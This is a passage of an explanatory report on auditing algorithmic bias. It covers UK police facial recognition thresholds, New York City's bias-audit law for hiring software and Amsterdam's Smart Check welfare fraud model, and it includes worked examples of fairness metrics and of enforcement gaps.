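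To find out, police would have to record what became of each possible match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives such figures for Scotland, where 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2%, led to a recorded positive match. Those searches also covered a second database, used in child abuse investigations, so the comparison with 56% is loose. Still, it seems that a possible match often does not lead to an identified suspect.

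The forces had a case for a low threshold, because an officer can discard a bad lead in a few minutes, whereas a missed one may leave a violent person free. If the human check works well, a low threshold does little harm to innocent people. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police gained the leads, while any harm fell on the people most likely to appear as false candidates, who had no say because they didn't know that anyone was making the choice. The data protection regulator didn't know either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with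 the Home Office and police.

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. It said that, at the setting police use, the software is more likely to suggest false matches from some groups, but only "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that the software at this setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database.

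The Home Office and the police chiefs would not disclose the threshold, but the 99% figure means it must be below 0.9, because the laboratory measured 91.9% at that setting. If the threshold is 0.8 or below, the false positive rates on the laboratory's photographs would be at least as high as those in the table.

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the local officials who oversee forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported.

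### The replacement, and the trouble with borrowed thresholds

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no false positives, so there were no differences between groups.

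Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a much lower threshold, 5% of all searches gave a false positive, but the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a much higher threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. Idemia's algorithm is clearly better than the old one, but police could still choose a threshold that produces these differences.

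A perfect score also suggests that the test had become too easy for the software. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that real probe images vary in quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit. The sample was also small. Black women accounted for roughly 590 of the searches for people not in the database, and zero false positives in that many searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

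The old software's bias may be partly due to its age. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were still using version 5.5 when Cognitec had reached 5.9. The company said its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. This is plausible, though it is the supplier's claim about its own product. A new version would have been worth testing in 2024, when the only options under discussion seem to have been a fairer threshold and a more productive one.

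Results for another product show that police can avoid a large gap between groups. An earlier study by the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It covered searches of stored images, live recognition and operator-initiated recognition. In live recognition, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs somebody with a phone and searches for the face at once. The forces' summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, reports no variation between groups for stored-image searches and operator-initiated recognition. For live recognition, it reports settings at which the groups did not differ significantly, one of which was a threshold of 0.6.

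Essex Police then said it would set its own live system to 0.6 or above to get equal false positive rates. But a competent laboratory had found that result in a different company's software, and Essex Police was using Corsight's, which the laboratory had not tested. The campaign group Big Brother Watch spotted the mistake, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A score of 0.6 does not mean the same thing in every product. Idemia's scores, for example, run into the thousands.

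Essex Police later paused its live facial recognition because of the risk of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes the National Physical Laboratory's subsequent tests of the software at three thresholds, with watchlists of up to 180,000 people. Essex Police needed that evidence before it chose a setting.

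### Reducing differences between groups to one number

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs larger comparisons, testing many developers' algorithms on the same images. British police relied on these tests to establish that NeoFace was accurate overall. NIST also reports errors by demographic group. It found that false positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred, according to *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

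NIST's tests can compare much narrower demographic groups than a study of 401 people can. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the system ranked first in March 2025 had a very uneven false positive rate. Among women from West Africa who were older than 65, it was 358 times the rate among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. A police force that chose a system by rank alone would have bought one with that disparity. The British test could not have detected a difference between groups this narrow, because it put Caribbean and African volunteers into one group and had only 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

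The laboratory followed parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard for testing biometric systems. These parts cover how to run tests and report error rates in general. Part 10, published in 2024, covers how to measure and report differences in performance between demographic groups. Buyers can more easily compare results from laboratories that use it, but it does not specify how large a difference a police force should accept.

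Buyers also tend to want one figure for fairness, and the choice of figure can hide the people a system serves worst. One such figure is the ratio of the highest group rate to the lowest. In the Police National Database test, this ratio is about 2.5 when comparing women with men and about 140 when comparing Black people with white people. Both ratios are correct, but a supplier would prefer to report the lower one.

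Even with the groups fixed, a ratio can improve after the wrong change. For example, five groups might have a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sixth a rate of 5%.

| | Five groups | Sixth group | Average of the six | Highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 0.1% | 5% | 0.92% | 50 |
| Version A | 0.01% | 5% | 0.84% | 500 |
| Version B | 1% | 5% | 1.67% | 5 |

Version A has a better average than the original, and version B has a much better ratio, but neither helps the sixth group. Version B looks fairer only because it is worse for everybody else. The ratio also cannot be calculated when the best-served group has no false positives, because that would mean dividing by zero. A buyer learns more from the worst-served group's false positive rate and the number of people used to calculate it.

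### From candidate to suspect

The Home Office defended the old software by pointing to the human check, which the National Physical Laboratory left out of its test. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the searches in practice, and the inspectors published their findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises the findings from the Guardian's coverage.

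The inspectors wrote that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the official name for searches of stored images. Some investigators didn't always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which make a reliable match less likely, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

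The inspectors describe this as a risk of wrongful arrest. They do not appear to have established how often it happens, and "a small number of cases" could be consistent with a check that usually works. But police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures reported by CaraComp. In about 216,000 searches, then, someone had to decide whether a possible match was the right person. If officers wrongly pursued a candidate after one in a thousand of those searches, they would have pursued more than 200 innocent people.

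Checking the software's candidates is also difficult. The software picks them from millions of people because they resemble the suspect, so the wrong ones are likely to be convincing. An operator comparing a blurred still with a set of lookalikes may reasonably feel sure and still be mistaken. A second officer who knows that the operator has confirmed the match is not a fully independent check.

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London. In live recognition, officers on the street are responsible for checking the system's matches. Wilding and Boffey report that officers detained Thompson for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. They did not arrest him, so he would not appear in any count of wrongful arrests. He has brought a legal case against the force.

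Thompson knew that a camera had picked him out, but people whose custody photographs turn up in a database search may never learn of it. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police were failing to log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without realising why. That would make it hard for the person to challenge the match and for the force to learn from the mistake. Some of these people should not have been in the database, because the inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Deleting those photographs would remove the risk of a false match that a more accurate algorithm would only reduce.

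The data protection regulator's audits had found related weaknesses a few months earlier. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports mixed results across a sample of forces in August 2026, including problems with training, oversight and record-keeping.

### Who gets searched

Police officers decide whose faces to search for on the street, whereas the laboratory decides in a laboratory test. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales Police chose for operator-initiated scans, compared with about 7% of the area's population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting. The software, NeoFace, had shown no variation between groups in this use.

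Even if the software makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, people whom officers scan more often will experience more mistakes. On these figures, an ethnic minority resident of South Wales was about four times as likely as a white resident to be scanned, and so would face about four times as many false matches. Arrests may be a better comparison than population, because officers mostly scan people they suspect of something. Ethnic minorities made up only 11% of arrests in the area, which still leaves a gap of about two and a half times. The force scanned only 271 people, including two children under ten, and says it is reviewing its approach.

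The same problem affects searches of the national database. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the mix of people in both the probe images and the database affects who appears on candidate lists. If police arrest members of one community more often, the database will contain more of their photographs, and they will have more chances of being falsely matched. A test on a balanced set of photographs cannot measure this effect because the imbalance has been removed. It also cannot measure how carefully an officer checks a candidate at the end of a long shift. Observing officers at work, a form of field testing, would give a better measure of this.

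The inspectors concluded that the law had not kept up with the technology and that no comprehensive statute governs its use. A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had said that the government intends to legislate and to create an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how national technological and operational standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough resources. Such standards could settle who chooses the threshold for the national database and whether the public may know that threshold.

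## New York City's bias audit for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain software to screen job applicants to have an outsider compare how men and women, and people of different races, fare under it. Employers must publish the results on their websites. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. The required measure is simple enough to calculate by hand, but it can miss a large gap between groups at a particular employer, and it doesn't cover disability or age.

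### What employers must audit and publish

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

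Suppose two employers buy the same program. One bases 40% of its decision on the program's score, 30% on a written test and 30% on an interview, so it needs an audit because the score counts the most. The other gives all three equal weight and doesn't need one. Applicants can't see these weights.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The auditor has a lot of freedom beyond a few required calculations. As Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules don't specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

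The employer must have the tool audited every year and publish a summary that includes where the data came from, how many people in each category applied and what share of them the tool favoured. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request an alternative. The rules don't require the employer to provide one, though disability law may. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

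### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for each combination of sex and race. The combinations can reveal gaps like the one for Black women in the police test.

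Employers usually judge such ratios by the four-fifths rule. A California advisory committee devised it in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on how employers select staff. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, which is an impact ratio below 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, calls this a rule of thumb. An employer may still have discriminated if its ratio is above 0.8, and may be able to defend a lower ratio by showing that its test is necessary for the job.

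Local Law 144 does not require a tool to meet a minimum impact ratio, whether 0.8 or any other figure. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in it. An employer could publish those results and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and the published results might help a rejected applicant sue.

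The 0.8 rule of thumb works better for some tools than for others. If a tool advances 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which looks acceptable, but the tool rejects the second group four times as often. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified. Other fairness measures compare how often each group is wrongly judged, and Amsterdam had to weigh several of them when it tested its welfare fraud model.

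For tools that give scores, the published impact ratio may have little to do with who gets selected. The auditor bases it on the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, but employers set their own cut-offs, often far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

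### One employer's gap in everyone's data

Many employers buy the same tool, and an auditor may combine their data. Suppose that two of them do this.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer X | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer Y | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.94 |

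Employer Y could publish the pooled ratio of 0.94, although its own ratio is 0.40. The gap at Y is far too large to be due to chance. Y may have set a higher cut-off than X, or the tool may work badly for women in the job Y is using it for. Someone considering a job at Y would learn nothing about this from the audit on Y's website.

Pooling data from several employers can also show a gap between men and women that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects half of its applicants and another selects a tenth, and each selects men and women at the same rate. If women apply mostly to the second employer and men mostly to the first, the pooled ratio will make the tool look heavily biased against women.

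The city's rules allow an employer to rely on pooled data if it has given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. In one of the rules' examples, an employer may use a pooled audit even though its own three years of data are enough for a statistically significant result. The rules don't require separate figures for each employer.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits that employers and vendors published between July 2023 and November 2024. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Audits of tools from HireVue, which sells video interview software, appeared on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and seemed to include results from the same analyses.

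If an employer has too few records of the tool's real use for a statistically significant audit, it may use test data, meaning data from any other source. It must then explain why and describe how the data were made. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had given imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group, however biased the tool is, so such an audit provides no evidence about the tool.

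### Applicants who are missing from the table

The law takes its categories from a federal form on which large employers report the sex and race of their staff. Age and disability aren't on the form, and the law doesn't require figures for them. According to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying helped keep the list of categories short.

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still include the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in that category and their selection rate. This rule mostly affects Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

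There is a statistical case for the exemption. In another of the city's sample audits, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. When one person can move a ratio across the four-fifths line, the ratio is a poor basis for accusing anybody of discrimination. But if auditors leave it out every year, nobody ever gathers enough evidence about these applicants. It would help if auditors pooled data from several years or employers for the smallest groups and kept the data for larger groups separate.

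The calculations also leave out applicants whose race or sex the employer doesn't know, often because they chose not to give it. The auditor must still report how many there were. Such applicants appeared in 83% of the audits and were the majority in several.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change a group's selection rate. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

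In the city's sample audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit left out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (170 / 640) to 66% (420 / 640), depending on how many of them the tool selected. If the most selected group's rate stayed the same, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

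Across the real audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this basis, though the researchers acknowledge that this worst case is unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants. Auditors could narrow the range with almost no extra work by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool had selected, which the law doesn't require.

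### Two complaints about disability and age

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman, known as D.K., who worked for the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, she had good performance reviews and applied for a promotion, which involved a video interview on HireVue's platform. She asked for a person to caption it, and Intuit refused. Intuit then denied her the promotion and advised her to practise active listening.

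According to the complaint, automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for some Indigenous speakers of English. The concern is reasonable, given how badly such software has handled other unusual speech. Both companies rejected the complaint. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment in this interview.

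If HireVue is right that no algorithm scored D.K.'s answers, an audit law like New York's would not have applied to her interview. If one did score them, the audit would still have had no category for deaf people and might have omitted the ratio for Indigenous women. Selection rates also don't measure whether an applicant could follow the questions. D.K.'s complaint about the captions doesn't depend on what the software did with her answers.

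Adding disability to the table would be difficult. Federal law generally stops employers from asking applicants about disabilities before offering them a job, so many employers have no data to give an auditor. A single disability category would also average the results of applicants who are deaf, use wheelchairs or have depression, although a video interview presents quite different problems for each group.

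The other, much larger case is against Workday, a supplier of recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer had rejected him, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after he applied. He argues that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability.

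Workday replied that it is not the employer and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue the claim that the tools have a discriminatory effect on all three grounds. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. She did not extend that approval to the disability claim, and she did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

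Local Law 144 places duties on employers but not on vendors such as Workday. A city has authority over employers within its borders but little over a software company in California. Yet the vendor has the records of many employers and can change the tool for all of them. If Mobley wins his suit against Workday, vendors across the country will have a reason, which New York's law doesn't give them, to test their tools for age and disability bias.

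### How many employers comply

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it doesn't represent, say, warehouses or restaurants. The search also missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

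The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it had anything to publish.

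Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The researchers calculated that the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Consumer Reports, which took part in the Cornell study, explains in *New Research* that lawyers may therefore advise employers that breaking the audit law is less risky than supplying evidence for a lawsuit.

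The published results look good on the whole. Wright and colleagues analysed 13 different audit reports and found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings differ less than they seem to, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one counts it towards the 53%. If employers tend to withhold poor results, the tools look fairer in both studies than they are.

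In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the city's bias audit law ineffective. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

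The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had taken the 32 names from work by Cornell and the ACLU on companies that had published audits, so the list left out any company that had illegally published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complainants and more use of the city's technology experts, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits. But the department refused to investigate why it receives so few complaints, or to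 set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. It's not surprising that relying on complaints turned up little evidence of non-compliance, because rejected applicants who don't know that software was involved have no reason to complain.

### What the law has achieved and how to repair it

The law's defenders can fairly say that almost none of this evidence would exist without it. Before 2023, employers had no general duty to publish how their hiring software treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of 116 audits into a public dataset. Because the audits used the same measure, the researchers could identify problems such as duplicate results. With a more sophisticated metric, auditors might have argued about methods, and smaller employers might have been unable to pay for the work.

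The law also created a market for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations, and one company, Eticas, has written software to run the required tests. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe that work and warn other cities and states about the law's limitations, including in the data it requires and the groups it covers. Eticas makes money from the law and may be calling for a more demanding one to get more business, but independent researchers have found many of the same problems.

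These defences support keeping the impact ratio as a minimum, but they are weaker as an argument for requiring nothing more, especially when some vendors and auditors present the results as proof of fairness. One auditor declared tools had "passed" even when the audit had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACLU, want future laws to cover more groups, including disabled, pregnant and older people. Where employers have no data on these groups, auditors could test the tool with pairs of applications that are identical except for a graduation date or a gap in employment due to illness. Auditors would need access to the tool, but they could make enough pairs to avoid the problem of small numbers. These invented applications would be much more informative than random scores because the tool itself would evaluate them.

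Publishing each employer's own ratio beside the pooled one would expose the gap at employer Y. Each employer's ratio should be calculated at the cut-off that employer uses. A small employer's ratio would be unreliable and should come with a margin of error, but it would at least describe the place where the applicant wants to work.

An auditor could check for the kind of problem D.K. complained about without using statistics. The auditor would apply for a job, ask for human captioning or extra time, and record whether the employer agreed, how long it took, and whether the interview software worked with the adjustment. A single refusal would show that something was wrong. This test would also cover interviews that no algorithm scores, which are outside the present law.

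Applicants also need to find the audits and be able to act on them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every audit on one public website. This would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching and stop employers from quietly replacing an old audit with a new one. The city would still miss employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't apply to them. To find them, it would have to require employers to declare which tools they use and how much weight they give each one, or inspect employers itself.

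The department may now be better able to look for violations. In 2026 the city gave it a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the department has also taken on personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it will have to divide its attention between these and hiring software.

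The city council is considering further rules on AI and held a hearing on a package of bills in October 2026. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) urged the council to set clear standards before enforcing them. Businesses have reason to ask for this, since so much of Local Law 144 depends on what "substantially assist" means.

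Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to notify people of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The law also protects disabled and older people, so an applicant like D.K. could rely on it without being counted in an audit's table. She would still have to prove her case, and without a published audit she would have less evidence to start with.

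## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tested its model for screening welfare applications much more thoroughly than New York requires employers to test hiring software. The city chose a measure of fairness, found that its first model did badly on it, corrected the model and tried the corrected version on real applicants. The city then cancelled the project in November 2023. It also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own data. A council representing benefit recipients had told the city in March 2022 to stop the project, before the city found that the model was biased against migrants.

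### What the city wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam was cautious because of a national scandal over childcare benefits. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed the benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism, adds that the profiling used parents' nationality, including dual nationality, which affected how closely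 officials checked parents and how hard they pursued repayments.

Amsterdam had also used a crude "Fraud Scorecard", which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, which it hoped would be fairer.

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, which can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

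Smart Check would do the initial screening of applications in place of a caseworker. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. In its documents, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

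### How the model scored an applicant

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

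The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postal codes, which can indicate ethnicity. The remaining characteristics were not necessarily neutral. For example, a recent immigrant may have an unusual address history.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with these data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. It covered honest mistakes as well as fraud, and employees could disagree about which mistakes were serious enough to qualify.

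Sennay Ghebreab, who runs a research laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations would reproduce their biases. If employees had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model would learn to flag that group more often. Testing on similar records might not reveal the error, because those records would reflect the same kind of human judgement.

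The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, before European law required a human rights assessment.

### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports obtained counts of correct and incorrect flags for different groups. The counts for the original model give the following rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

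| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first row compares selection rates, as New York's impact ratio does, and shows that the model flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants fared better on the measure in the second row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A city that wanted to show its model was fair to migrants could have published only the second row without misstating any figures.

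Amsterdam chose the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. The city reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them, and that every group should bear an equal part of that harm. It rejected the second measure because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency.

This was a defensible choice, but it makes the gap look smaller than it is for people who have done nothing wrong. The third measure divides by all applicants, including those whose applications did need investigating, while the fourth, the false positive rate, excludes them. Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, but 1.7 times as likely among applicants with nothing to investigate.

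### Why the measures conflict

Choosing a measure is unavoidable because equality on some measures rules out equality on others when groups have different rates of what the model predicts. Three quantities determine the false positive rate (FPR). The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that is worth investigating. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are right. The miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of cases worth investigating that the model fails to flag.

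The model rightly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, which is Amsterdam's measure. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share with nothing to investigate, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 20% in one group and 40% in the other.

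| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth investigating | 200 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Missed | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged, share of everyone | 8% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 80 / 800 = 10% | 160 / 600 ≈ 27% |

In both groups, a flag is equally likely to be correct and the model misses the same share of cases. Yet an innocent member of group B is nearly three times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent member of group A. A city could lower B's false positive rate to 10% by cutting the wrong flags in that group from 160 to 60. If the model still found 240 cases, its precision in B would rise to 80%, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a member of B than against a member of A. If precision stayed at 60%, the model could correctly flag only 90 people in B and would miss 310 of the 400 cases.

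The conflict would disappear only if the base rates were equal or the model never flagged anyone wrongly, and neither was true in Amsterdam. The rates that Lighthouse Reports published imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in its data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Both figures are much higher than the 7% that caseworkers usually flagged, so the applicants can't have been a typical sample.

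Those base rates come from investigators' judgements. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% reflects their bias rather than a real difference between applicants, and any formula that uses the two rates uncorrected will include that bias. Lighthouse Reports also overstates the conflict when it suggests that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A more accurate model can reduce wrong flags in every group and narrow several gaps at once. But it can't make precision, miss rates and false positive rates all equal across groups while it still flags some people wrongly and the base rates differ.

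### The first bias and the attempt to remove it

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this test, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

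The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

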